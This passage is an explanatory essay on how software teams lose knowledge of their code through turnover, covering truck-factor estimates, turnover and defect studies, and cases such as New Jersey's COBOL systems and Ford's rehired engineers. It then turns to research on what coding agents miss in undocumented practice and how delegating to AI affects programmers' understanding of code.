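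In 1991 Wegner and two colleagues asked pairs of people to memorise facts without talking to each other. Dating couples remembered more between them than pairs of strangers did. But when the experimenters told each pair who should remember which subjects, the couples did worse than the strangers, presumably because the instructions clashed with a division of labour they already had. Reorganising a company's teams might disrupt their shared memory in a similar way, even if nobody leaves.

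For *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, Robillard interviewed 27 developers and managers at three companies and heard of failures in all three kinds of memory. Developers who had moved to other teams forgot features they had built. Staff looking for an expert sometimes had to go through a chain of acquaintances in another country. One company deleted a departing employee's recordings, and elsewhere people needed an expert to find the right document.

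Some departures did less harm. One engineer left a phone number when retiring and then wrote notes for the people who took over. At a small company, an executive asked a departing colleague to pick out the pull requests that contained the important code and explain them step by step. The team then used them as a model.

### The truck factor

The truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave most of a codebase without anyone who knows it. The name comes from a joke about how many colleagues a truck would have to hit before a project was in serious trouble.

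Researchers can't observe directly who knows a file, so they estimate it from the commit history. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, used a formula by Thomas Fritz and others, who had fitted it to programmers' own ratings of how well they knew their code. It gives each person a degree of authorship (DOA) for each file:

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × *FA* + 0.164 × *DL* − 0.321 × ln(1 + *AC*)

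*FA* is 1 if the person created the file and 0 if not, *DL* is the number of changes that person has made to it, and *AC* is the number of changes other people have made. Because of the logarithm, each further change by someone else lowers the score by less than the one before.

Suppose Ana created the ticket agency's payment file and has changed it nine times since, while Ben has changed it four times. Ana scores 3.293 + 1.098 + 1.476 − 0.517 = 5.35, and Ben scores 3.293 + 0.656 − 0.739 = 3.21. Avelino and colleagues count someone as an author of a file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75 percent of the highest score for that file. Ben fails both tests, so Ana is the only author.

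Now suppose that the agency's codebase has ten files and four programmers, and that the same calculation for every file gives these authors:

| Programmer | Author of files |
|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Ben | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Chloe | 8, 9 |
| Dan | 10 |

The algorithm repeatedly removes the programmer with the most files and checks how many files still have an author. Removing Ana leaves files 1 to 4 without an author, but the other six still have one. Ben has the most files among the remaining programmers, and removing him leaves files 5, 6 and 7 without an author too. Only three of the ten files still have an author, which is less than half, so the algorithm stops. The truck factor is 2, the number of programmers removed.

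Avelino and colleagues applied this method to 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website that hosts codebases. The truck factor was 1 in 34 percent of them and 2 in another 31 percent. Linux had the highest, at 57, even though the researchers left out its drivers, the code for particular devices. Which files are counted can greatly change the result. Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 with its thousands of installation recipes and 2 without them.

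The researchers also asked the projects' developers whether losing these people would cause trouble. Developers from 57 projects gave a clear answer. Those from 30 projects agreed at least partly that it would, and those from the other 27 disagreed, mostly because they thought others could take over.

### Authors who don't know their code

The formula credits people for writing a file, not for understanding it, so someone who has reviewed every change but never made one doesn't count as knowing the file. It also leaves out time. If Ana left tomorrow, Ben would count as an author of the payment file only once his total reached nine changes, and Ana would remain one until he reached 24, even if that took ten years. Several developers in the survey complained that the method keeps counting original authors for too long. One who worked on the language Clojure added that even the original author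 has to approach old code with "essentially fresh eyes".

Coding agents make the problem worse. Suppose an agent wrote all the code committed under Ben's name, and he approved it without reading it. The calculated truck factor is still 2, but if Ana leaves, only files 8, 9 and 10 have anyone who understands them, so the real truck factor is 1. *The Substrate Collapse* argues that in such a codebase the truck factor accurately measures the concentration of authorship, which people mistake for the concentration of knowledge.

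*Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that once an agent's session ends, there is no colleague to ask about the change it made. Naming the agent as the author in the commit history wouldn't solve this, and would make the agent look like a very productive colleague who never leaves.

### Do departures cause faults?

In 2010 Audris Mockus published a study of a large telephone-switching system at Avaya, a telecommunications company, comparing changes in the organisation with the defects that customers reported. According to Aranda's summary in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* (2011), customers were more likely to report defects in code that people had recently left. The arrival of newcomers made no apparent difference, perhaps because they started with simple tasks. The complexity of the code mattered more than either departures or arrivals, but Mockus's measures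 of organisational change still explained over 20 percent of the variation in how fault-prone the code was.

Two years earlier, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili had studied Windows Vista in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*. Vista had more than 50 million lines of code in 3,404 binaries (files of machine instructions that make up the finished product). The researchers described the organisation behind each binary with eight measures, including how many engineers had worked on it, how many of those had since left Microsoft, and how widely the work was spread across departments. They used these measures to predict which binaries would be prone to failure in the six months after release.

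Predictions from the eight organisational measures identified 84 percent of the failure-prone binaries, and about 86 percent of the binaries they flagged were failure-prone. Predictions from code complexity identified only 66 percent, and 79 percent of their flags were correct. This is good evidence that organisation matters, but weaker evidence about departures, because the accuracy figures are for all eight measures together.

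The Vista study also shows how quickly the people working on a component can change. On average, an older binary had 31 engineers, of whom only two had worked on it for the previous release, Windows Server 2003. Another 15 had contributed code to earlier versions of Windows, so most teams had some general experience.

Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015), in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, repeated Mockus's analysis on Google's Chrome browser and unexpectedly got the opposite result. After they adjusted for the number of people sharing each part of the code, both departures and arrivals were associated with fewer defects. One possible explanation is that Avaya was outsourcing work and laying people off, while the Chrome team was growing quickly and had people who could take over from those who left. But the adjustment may also have affected the result, and two projects are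 too few to settle the matter.

### Who takes over

*Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, a 2016 paper by Rigby, Zhou and colleagues, studied turnover in Chrome and an Avaya project by tracking the files that departing programmers had written. It counted a file as abandoned once people who had left were the last to change at least 90 percent of its lines. Departures from the Avaya project left an average of 209 files abandoned per quarter, but the researchers estimated that the number would be 642 or more in the worst 5 percent of quarters. That estimate is rough because they had only eight quarters of Avaya data.

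Experienced colleagues adopted most of the abandoned files. According to Wilson's (2021) review, which has the same title as the study, 81 percent of the developers who took over files at Avaya had been there at least a year, compared with 54 percent at Chrome. The researchers also simulated random departures, which usually caused larger losses than the real ones, perhaps because the people who know most are less likely to leave. The truck factor gives an even more pessimistic estimate than these simulations because it assumes that the most important people leave first.

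But many abandoned files stay abandoned for years. Nassif and Robillard, in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, repeated the analysis on eight open-source projects. In seven of them, at least a quarter of the abandoned files stayed that way for two years or more. This may do no harm if nobody needs to change those files. But the loss can also go unnoticed for years, as with the shop's retry delay, which nobody asked about until Ruth wanted to change it.

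Whole projects can recover too. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, examined 1,932 popular projects. In 315 of them, all the main developers, identified by the truck factor algorithm, had stopped contributing for at least a year. Of these projects, 128 (41 percent) attracted at least one new main developer, and usually one was enough. In about half of the recoveries, everyone who took over had contributed to the project before, so some institutional memory remained.

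The researchers surveyed 33 of the people who took over and asked them about barriers. The most common answers were lack of time (seven people) and difficulty getting permission to change the main codebase (five). Four mentioned having to keep the software compatible with what its users already relied on, which does require knowledge of the system, and three mentioned lack of experience.

These recoveries count against the bleakest reading of Naur, on which a program dies with its original team. But the survey reached only people who had succeeded, so it would have missed anyone who gave up because the code was incomprehensible.

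In a larger study, *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) used the same method on 36,464 projects, including many small ones, and found that about 90 percent had lost all their main developers at least once. Only 27 percent of those attracted a new one. Some of these losses were probably long breaks. When Avelino and colleagues checked the one-year rule, they found that 18 percent of main developers had returned after more than a year without contributing. Projects also stop because people no longer want the software, so a failure to recover doesn't show that knowledge was missing.

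### New Jersey's unemployment system

In the spring of 2020, businesses across the United States closed because of Covid-19, and new weekly claims for unemployment benefits rose from under 300,000 to more than six million within two weeks. Many states processed claims with decades-old programs written in COBOL, a language dating from 1959. In early April, New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, publicly asked for volunteers who knew COBOL. This looked like a clear case of lost knowledge, in which the programmers had retired and nobody could keep their systems running.

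But the historian Mar Hicks reported in *Built to Last* (2020) that the COBOL programs kept working, while the website where people filed claims, written in the much newer language Java, failed under the load. Florida had replaced its old system in 2013, and the new one also failed badly. Underinvestment explains these breakdowns better than forgetting does. Federal money for running the systems depended largely on the number of claims, so it had shrunk during years of low unemployment.

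Lost knowledge probably mattered more when the rules changed. In late March, Congress added $600 a week to everyone's benefit. It chose a flat amount partly because officials warned that many states couldn't quickly reprogram their systems to replace a share of each person's wages. Programmers who knew the old code might have made that change sooner, though some systems may have been hard for anyone to change.

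One can separate the two causes by asking whether the failure would still have happened if the original programmers had still worked there. The overloaded website would probably have failed anyway, but the changes to benefits might have gone faster. Underinvestment also caused some of the loss of knowledge, because the states could have paid people to learn the old systems before the experts retired.

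### Ford's veteran engineers

The computer scientist Mary Shaw (2026) cites a more recent case in *Correctness, confidence, and context*. She says that Ford lost critical knowledge by trying to replace people with AI, and is now trying to hire senior engineers back. These engineers work mostly on cars, not software, but a software company could lose knowledge in a similar way.

Ford's executives have confirmed part of the story. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that over three years the company hired 350 veterans, some former employees and others from suppliers, to train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that were working poorly. Charles Poon, the vice-president of vehicle hardware engineering, said that "we didn't pay as much attention as we should have" to the experience of Ford's most knowledgeable engineers. *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers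 After AI Falls Short* (Rosenholtz) also quotes him as saying that Ford had mistakenly thought that just introducing AI and giving it the company's design requirements would produce a high-quality product.

The evidence that Ford had replaced these people with AI is weaker. In a statement to Rosenholtz's publication, Ford said it had added the specialists "through internal promotions or new talent", and did not mention rehiring anyone it had replaced. AfroTech, citing the BBC, reports that Poon admitted the engineers had left before Ford could use their knowledge to train its tools. The evidence best supports the account that Ford neglected its experienced engineers, then found that AI could not replace their knowledge.

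The veterans now run mandatory weekly design reviews. In a year, Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's new-car quality survey. It had also reorganised its engineering and manufacturing in 2023 and installed more than 1,000 cameras for AI inspections, so it is hard to tell how much the veterans contributed. Ford could hire them only because they had learned the work by doing it, and the members of a software team may not have learned theirs that way if agents wrote the code from the start.

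## Undocumented practice and what coding agents miss

Undocumented practice means the conventions and habits a software team follows when changing its code but has not written down. New members have to learn these as well as the code, and they often discover one only when a colleague sends a change back.

At the ticket agency, for example, programmers might put all code that contacts a bank in one folder, although it would run anywhere else. They might avoid a library (a package of ready-made code) for handling dates because it once printed the wrong day on tickets, but keep it installed because one old report still uses it. Reviewers might reject any pull request that both fixes a bug and tidies the code around it, because the team couldn't easily undo one change without the other.

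These habits differ from design rationale, because a team can keep a habit after everyone has forgotten the reason for it. They aren't part of the specification either, so a change could violate all three habits and still do exactly what the customer asked for.

An agent could probably work out the rule about the folder, because all the existing bank code is in it. The rule about the library is harder to infer, because an agent looking for a way to print a date would find the library installed and in use, with no sign that the team regrets it. The rule about mixed changes doesn't show in the code, because rejected changes, like rejected designs, usually leave no trace there, though old review comments might reveal it.

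Some people who build coding agents think such gaps explain many of the agents' failures. Cognition, which makes the agent Devin, says in its announcement *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) that models struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints. Jiang and colleagues, who built PRAXIS, call missing tacit knowledge the root cause of failure on specialised code. The rival explanation is that agents often have the information they need but lack the skill to use it, in which case writing more down won't help a company much.

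A rule that is missing from a request may be documented in a guide elsewhere in the codebase, or it may show up as a pattern in the code. An agent can find both by looking. If only people know the rule, the agent can't find it in the codebase, but it could ask them.

### A slowdown and an unreliable repeat

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. One of several causes METR suggested was that the developers had a great deal of knowledge about their projects that the AI tools lacked. But people who have worked on a project for years are also unusually fast without help, so AI could have slowed them down even if the tools had all of that knowledge.

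METR began a larger study in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals included zero. In February, METR (2026) explained why neither figure is reliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back tasks for the same reason, so the study missed many of the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once couldn't accurately measure their time on each task.

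METR thinks AI probably speeds these developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. If METR is right, unwritten context is slightly less likely to have been the main cause of the original slowdown, because the projects presumably had almost as many unwritten habits a year later, while the tools had improved a lot.

### What maintainers send back

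In March 2026, METR published a more direct measure of what agents miss than working speed. Four maintainers (the people who decide what enters a project's code) reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The pull requests were meant to fix real faults from SWE-bench Verified, and nearly all had passed the benchmark's tests. The agents used five models released between 2024 and September 2025.

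The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR treated this as the highest rate an agent could fairly reach and scaled the models' scores to it, so a model whose fixes the maintainers accepted 34 percent of the time would score 50 percent. After this adjustment, the merge rates were on average about 24 percentage points below the test scores. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

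The 68 percent figure means that maintainers wanted changes to almost a third of the fixes their own projects had already accepted. Reviewers' standards evidently vary from person to person or from year to year, so a team would have to agree on them before it could write them all down.

METR doesn't claim that the gap shows a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR also thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The maintainers' reasons for rejection included fixes that didn't work or that broke other code, which are hard to attribute to unwritten habits. Even the category "code quality" covered needlessly long code as well as departures from the project's standards.

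The differences between models also suggest that skill mattered. GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than Anthropic's models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. All of them worked from the same codebases, so the better models closed some of the gap without any extra documentation. They may have inferred more from the code, or learned more about these well-known projects in training.

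*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark based on maintainers' judgement. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects prepared 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each, and listed what they would check in a review. Some items are blockers, meaning that failing one would be enough to stop a merge. A solution that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other solution scores the weighted total of the items it satisfies.

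In October 2026, Cognition published scores for version 2.0 of FrontierCode, which has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent, down from 54.6 percent on version 1.1, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8 percent, down from 53.3 percent. These are average scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition reports the share of tasks passed separately.

These scores don't measure undocumented practice. The prompts include each project's guidelines for testing, formatting and style, and Lu and colleagues consider a task defective if it tests for behaviour that an agent couldn't learn from the instructions or the codebase. That rule is fair to the models, but it excludes anything that only the maintainers know.

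Their published example looks more like poor judgement than missing information. The task was to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning the program prints. When a warning was several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The result on the screen is the same, but a good programmer could have foreseen on their first day on the project that if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each will end up there.

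### Agents that don't ask

Jiang and colleagues describe a failure that is harder to classify. An agent had to write the setup function for a program that finds passages relevant to a user's question and gives them to a language model. The program converts the question and each passage into a list of numbers, then picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's.

Elsewhere in the code, the program puts each question into a fixed template before converting it to numbers. The agent left this template out when converting the passages, so their numbers aren't properly comparable with those for the questions. It also didn't add the language model to a shared list, so other parts of the program that look it up there would silently use a default model. The agent's function ran without errors but failed every test. The agent never looked for either rule, and its log gave no sign that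 it suspected anything was missing.

Jiang and colleagues say knowledge like this exists only in developers' minds. But here the template and the lookups are both in the code, and a patient reader could have inferred the rules from them, just as someone could have followed OpenSSL's random data to line 247. The agent didn't know the rules, and it also lacked the skill or caution to find them.

PRAXIS relies on the code containing such clues. It hides the body of an existing function, has an agent rewrite it from a description, and runs both versions on the same inputs. The agent revises its version when the results differ, then writes notes on the rules it had missed. When an agent later opens related code, PRAXIS shows it the notes without the agent having to search for them.

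The researchers tested this on KoCo-Bench, a set of programming tasks from specialised AI projects. With the notes, an agent's success rate rose from 19 to 32 percent using DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 16 to 43 percent using GPT-5.5, but only from 26 to 27 percent using Qwen3.6-Plus. GPT-5.5 did worst of the three without the notes, which is odd for such a capable model, so part of its large gain may have another cause. When PRAXIS used an ordinary search to find relevant notes instead of attaching them to the code, DeepSeek's rate was 28 percent, four points lower, which is modest support for the view that agents don't notice what they lack.

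Coding agents sometimes notice that information is missing and still don't ask for it. In *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), agents built customer-service chatbots for simulated businesses. They received the business's records, and in some tasks they could also question a simulated client, played by a language model, with 20 to 25 requirements that weren't in the records. The agents asked at most four questions. One wrote a list of open questions in a planning file and never sent it. Another searched three times for a memo that the records mentioned, then decided that the gap was "inherent to the task", although the client would have supplied the missing figure, $2,500, in answer to a single question.

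Builds in which the agent asked no questions scored 0.16 on average, and those in which it asked four or more averaged 0.50. The size of this difference suggests that asking helps, but some of the difference may come from easier tasks or more careful runs, since the researchers didn't assign agents to ask or stay silent.

But the largest losses came from written records that the agents hadn't read. In the banking tasks with the largest collection of records, agents opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files and relied on keyword searches for the rest. The chatbots they built for those tasks passed about 1 percent of the tests. Across all 53 tasks, chatbots built by the best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 23.9 percent, compared with 82.2 percent for chatbots built by an expert who knew the requirements from the start.

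Shi and colleagues also raised the score on one telecommunications task from 31 to 67 percent with a one-line hint that required no knowledge of the business. The hint was to organise the chatbot so that it sorted requests by purpose and checked each action before taking it, which any competent designer could have suggested.

### Giving agents the missing text

Many teams now try to close the gap with context files, which give agents general instructions. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) summarises earlier studies of these files, which disagreed. Lulla and colleagues found that the files made agents faster, while Gloaguen and colleagues found that the files raised costs by more than 20 percent and made no significant difference to whether agents completed their tasks.

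Khatri tested two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on up to 17 real changes from three Python projects. Each agent attempted each change three times with no context file, three times with the whole file in its instructions, and three times with wiki pages it could open. Claude Code succeeded in 53 percent of runs without context and 56 percent with either the file or the wiki. Codex succeeded in 59 percent without context, 57 percent with the file and 53 percent with the wiki.

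To find out why context didn't help, Khatri examined attempts that failed only one to four tests, and concluded that the agents had lacked skill, not knowledge of the project. One agent had built a whole optimisation correctly except for one bug, which does look like a failure of skill. The cause is less clear in another case, where the maintainers wanted a program to renew its login token before the token expired, and the agent wrote code that renewed it after a request had failed. Khatri treats this as a poor design choice, but the agent might have chosen differently if someone had told it what the maintainers wanted.

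The study was also too small to detect moderate effects reliably. Khatri calculates that it would have detected even a 30-point difference only 57 percent of the time. And a context file, by definition, contains documented practice. The files in the study were ordinary guides of 248 to 1,236 words, written without the 17 tasks in mind, so the result is evidence against expecting much from general guides. Khatri leaves open what would happen if an agent received the one fact it needed and couldn't infer.

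In a project called opshin, warning an agent that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes did change how it worked. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning. When its instructions included the project's guide, which contained the warning, it averaged 2.44 runs and finished about a quarter sooner, though these results come from only a handful of tasks.

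*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang et al., 2026) describes RepoNorm, a system that tries to give agents more relevant text. It uses a language model to collect a project's rules from its guides and from patterns in its code, and looks for counterexamples before accepting each rule. For example, the text-formatting library Jinja requires contributors to describe each change in a file called a changelog. One agent added a feature to Jinja that passed all 171 tests, but it didn't update the changelog because the request hadn't mentioned it.

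Three models attempted 121 tasks with and without RepoNorm's rules. The researchers measured how often the models followed rules about contributions, such as adding tests and changelog entries, and rules about behaviour, such as staying compatible with older code:

| Model | Contribution rules followed, without → with | Behavioural rules followed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% → 49% | 96% → 96% |
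| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32% → 43% | 95% → 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25% → 33% | 88% → 90% |

The changes in behaviour were small, and all three could easily be due to chance. But there was little room for improvement, because the agents already followed about nine in ten behavioural rules without help. Many of these rules are closely tied to making the feature work, and an agent can infer them from the request and the surrounding code.

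The share of tasks on which the agents passed all the functional tests also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points when they had the rules, but these gains weren't statistically significant. Ordinary documentation from another system, CodeWiki, helped two of the three models about as much. Any gain in working code may therefore have come from a general introduction to the project rather than from its rules.

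The contribution rules are a better example of missing knowledge. Adding a line to a changelog takes almost no skill, so an agent that fails to do it either doesn't know the rule or has ignored it. Often, though, the project had written the rule down and the agent hadn't looked for it. Even with RepoNorm, the agents broke at least half of these rules, partly because RepoNorm's rules fully covered only 22 percent of the ones the researchers considered relevant to the tasks.

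### How much failure missing knowledge explains

These studies allow a rough estimate. If an agent succeeds on 20 percent of tasks without extra text and 36 percent with it, the text has removed 16 of every 80 failures, or a fifth. The same calculation for the three studies that supplied text gives:

| Study | Model | Success without text | Success with text | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
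| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 16.0% | 42.8% | 32% |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.1% | 32.1% | 16% |
| | Qwen3.6-Plus | 26.0% | 27.5% | 2% |
| He and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.5% | 68.6% | 22% |
| | Qwen 3.5 Flash | 44.6% | 52.1% | 13% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30.6% | 36.4% | 8% |
| Khatri (whole context file) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 55.6% | 5% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 56.9% | none |

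Missing knowledge of the project plausibly explains about a tenth to a third of failures on tests of whether code works, though this range is my judgement rather than a measurement. It may be too high because PRAXIS's notes come from practice on similar functions, and may teach an agent not only the rules but also how to write such code. On the other hand, none of the texts was complete, and benchmark designers try to remove tasks that nobody could solve from the materials provided, so the true share could be larger. I expect it to be higher in a private payment system, where the crucial fact may be a bank's 60-second delay.

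A single percentage also obscures failures caused by a lack of both knowledge and skill. Suppose an agent fails 100 tasks. Supplying the missing facts alone would fix 15, switching to a stronger model alone would fix another 30, and 25 more would need both. Missing knowledge then contributes to 40 failures, but researchers who gave the facts to the original model would count only 15.

Some failures clearly come from missing knowledge and others from missing skill. The agents that chose the wrong login module did so because they lacked one note, while those that struggled with CABRA's merging task had all the information they needed. To separate the two causes in less clear cases, researchers would have to vary knowledge and skill in the same experiment.

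They could start with about 200 past changes to private codebases, which no model has seen in training. Khatri's simulations suggest that it takes 120 to 200 tasks to detect a ten-point effect reliably. Before seeing any agent's work, the maintainers would write down, for each change, the facts about the project that a good outsider couldn't be expected to know. A weaker and a stronger model would then attempt every change under four conditions:

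1. The agent gets only the request.
2. It also gets the maintainers' facts.
3. It gets an equally long text of true but irrelevant facts about the project, in case any extra text affects its work.
4. It gets only the request, but a maintainer will answer its questions.

Other maintainers would review the results without knowing which model or condition produced them. If the relevant facts helped much more than the irrelevant ones, the agents had lacked knowledge. If the facts helped but the chance to ask questions didn't, the agents had failed to ask for what they needed. Failures that only the stronger model avoided would suggest that the weaker model lacked skill. Experienced programmers new to the project should also attempt some of the changes, to check whether the maintainers' facts are enough for a capable person.

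The maintainers could list only what they can put into words. If an agent failed because it had no sense of what fits the design, researchers would count that as a lack of skill, although a human newcomer might need a year on the team to develop that sense.

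## How programmers come to understand code, and what delegation changes

A newcomer learns a team's software largely by changing it, getting some of the changes wrong and finding out why. If agents make the changes, the newcomer may finish just as much work but learn less. Experienced programmers run the same risk with any code that is new to them, including code an agent has just written for them.

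Before AI, researchers had little reason to test how well people understand code they produced themselves. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, went through a survey of 95 code comprehension experiments and found none that did. The older research is mostly about reading other people's code, but it explains a good deal about what understanding code involves.

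### Reading other people's code

Someone reading code builds what researchers call a mental model, a picture of what the parts of a program do and how they affect one another. Someone with a good mental model can predict what the program will do without running it. A mental model is less than a theory in Naur's sense, because it need not include the reasons for the design.

People build mental models of code bottom-up or top-down, as Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen (2025) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants*. A bottom-up reader of the ticket agency's payment service starts with single lines. One line charges the card, the next waits and the next charges again, so the reader infers that together they are a retry. A top-down reader already expects a payment service to retry, looks for signs of it, and recognizes it from the second `bank.charge`. Novices mostly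 read bottom-up and experienced developers more often top-down, though many people switch between the two. Top-down reading is faster, but the reader's expectations can be wrong. Someone used to banks that catch duplicate charges instantly may assume that this one does too.

For *Mental Models and Software Maintenance* (1987), Littman, Pinto and colleagues filmed experienced programmers adding a feature to a personnel database program of about 250 lines. Some read systematically, following the data through the whole program. Others read as needed, studying only the parts they thought the change would touch. The systematic readers made changes that worked, while the others failed because they missed ways that separate parts of the program affected each other. The programmers chose their own strategies, though, so the systematic readers may have been better programmers to begin with.

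Nobody can read the whole Linux kernel line by line. When Koenemann and Robertson (1991) watched experts modify a complex program, the experts read code as they needed it, and went line by line only where the code was directly relevant or their guesses had failed. People who maintain large systems therefore rely on partial mental models, and have to judge which parts of the system they can safely ignore.

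Programmers also tend not to write these models down. LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006), in *Maintaining Mental Models*, surveyed and interviewed developers at Microsoft. The developers put great effort into recovering knowledge about code by exploring it and interrupting colleagues, but they kept what they learned only in memory, so the next person had to start again.

For *Measuring Program Comprehension* (2018), Xia, Bao and colleagues recorded what 78 professional developers did on their computers over 3,148 working hours, and classified about 58 percent of that time as comprehension. The figure is rough, because a recording can't show whether someone looking at a file is thinking about it. It still suggests that an agent can save more time by reading code than by typing it, but reading is how people build their mental models.

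### Finding errors in prompted code

Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they ask people questions about a program, or have them extend it or find errors in it. Finishing a task used to be reasonable evidence of understanding, but when a programmer uses AI, it may only show that the AI is good. So in most of the new experiments, researchers take the AI away before the test.

Oertel and colleagues gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java tasks, such as calculating an invoice. Each person wrote one solution alone, produced another by prompting a chatbot, and only read the description of the third task. The researchers varied which task was done in which way. They then planted four errors in each solution the person had produced and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. The errors included reversed conditions and numbers that were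 off by one. The researchers asked people to find the errors without help, and had not told them to expect this test.

| | Wrote it alone | Prompted a chatbot | Had never seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per error | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

The times come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks and reduces the influence of very slow searches. The plain averages are 37.1 seconds for people's own code, 60.4 for code they had prompted and 108.5 for a stranger's code. On either measure, people knew the code they had prompted much better than a stranger's code, but less well than their own. The evidence for the gap between prompted code and their own is weaker, since a gap in search times this large would turn up by chance about four times in a hundred if people knew both equally well.

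Prompting saved about ten minutes of programming per task, and the later search for errors took only 30 seconds longer, so people would have to come back to the code about 20 times to lose the time they had saved. The missed errors could matter more than the longer search. With four errors in each solution, people missed about one more error for every three solutions they had prompted, and in a payment service a single missed error could take far more than ten minutes to deal with.

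Part of the advantage came from memory. People said they recognized 59 percent of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34 percent in prompted code. Someone who remembers typing `>` will notice a `<` without having to work out what the code does. Memory for exact lines fades, so the gap might be smaller a year later.

About half of the participants thought they understood their two solutions equally well, and most of the rest felt surer of the one they had written. Yet they didn't test the prompted code noticeably more. Ten admitted checking it only superficially, and one of them said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

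### Remembering code and explaining it

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of AI help as 54 computer science students built a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some students used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt most of the code themselves. Afterwards, the students answered questions about their own code.

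The agent users built more accurate games than the chatbot users but did worse on three of the four types of question. The largest gap came when students saw two pieces of code that did the same thing and had to pick out their own. Chatbot users were right 96 percent of the time and agent users 59 percent, only a little better than guessing. But that question mostly tests memory for wording, and people can understand a program well without remembering how they phrased it. The gap on questions about what a piece of code was for is more worrying. Chatbot users got 86 percent of those right and agent users 63 percent.

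The groups scored almost the same, 75 and 74 percent, on questions about what would happen to the game if a particular piece of code were changed. The questions may have been too easy, or people who work with an agent may still learn how their program behaves and lose mainly the ability to explain how the code produces that behaviour.

The students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used the agent did about as well as the others, apparently because they started with better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the chatbot users did better.

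*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between results and memory. The study analysed 55 students in or just past their first programming course, who did three exercises with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT users scored 89 percent on the exercises and the others 69 percent, but on a recall quiz straight afterwards the ChatGPT users scored 41 percent and the others 53 percent. Two days later the quiz scores were 39 and 52 percent, so neither group had forgotten noticeably faster than the other. By then, 41 percent of the ChatGPT users couldn't recall any line of code they had submitted, compared with 4 percent of the others.

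The ChatGPT users also finished sooner, in about 16 minutes instead of 24. Their first quiz score per minute of work was slightly higher, at 2.5 percentage points against 2.2. This calculation is crude because the quiz included general questions that some students could have answered beforehand. But the ChatGPT users may have learned less only because they spent less time with the code. If so, they could have made up the difference by studying it for the eight minutes they had saved.

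### Why writing teaches

Time doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 developers, nearly all with at least four years of coding experience, to learn a new library with or without an AI assistant. The library, Trio, helps Python programs do several things at once. The assistant could write complete, correct solutions to both assigned tasks. According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50 percent on a quiz taken without AI, while the other group averaged 67 percent. The groups took about the same time, 23 minutes with AI and 25 without, though some people in the AI group spent much of that time writing questions to the assistant. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding agents and had no obvious interest in this result.

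The quiz was about a library, so it measured a skill developers could use elsewhere rather than knowledge of one codebase. But the largest gap in scores was on debugging questions, and people who check an agent's work need to be able to debug it.

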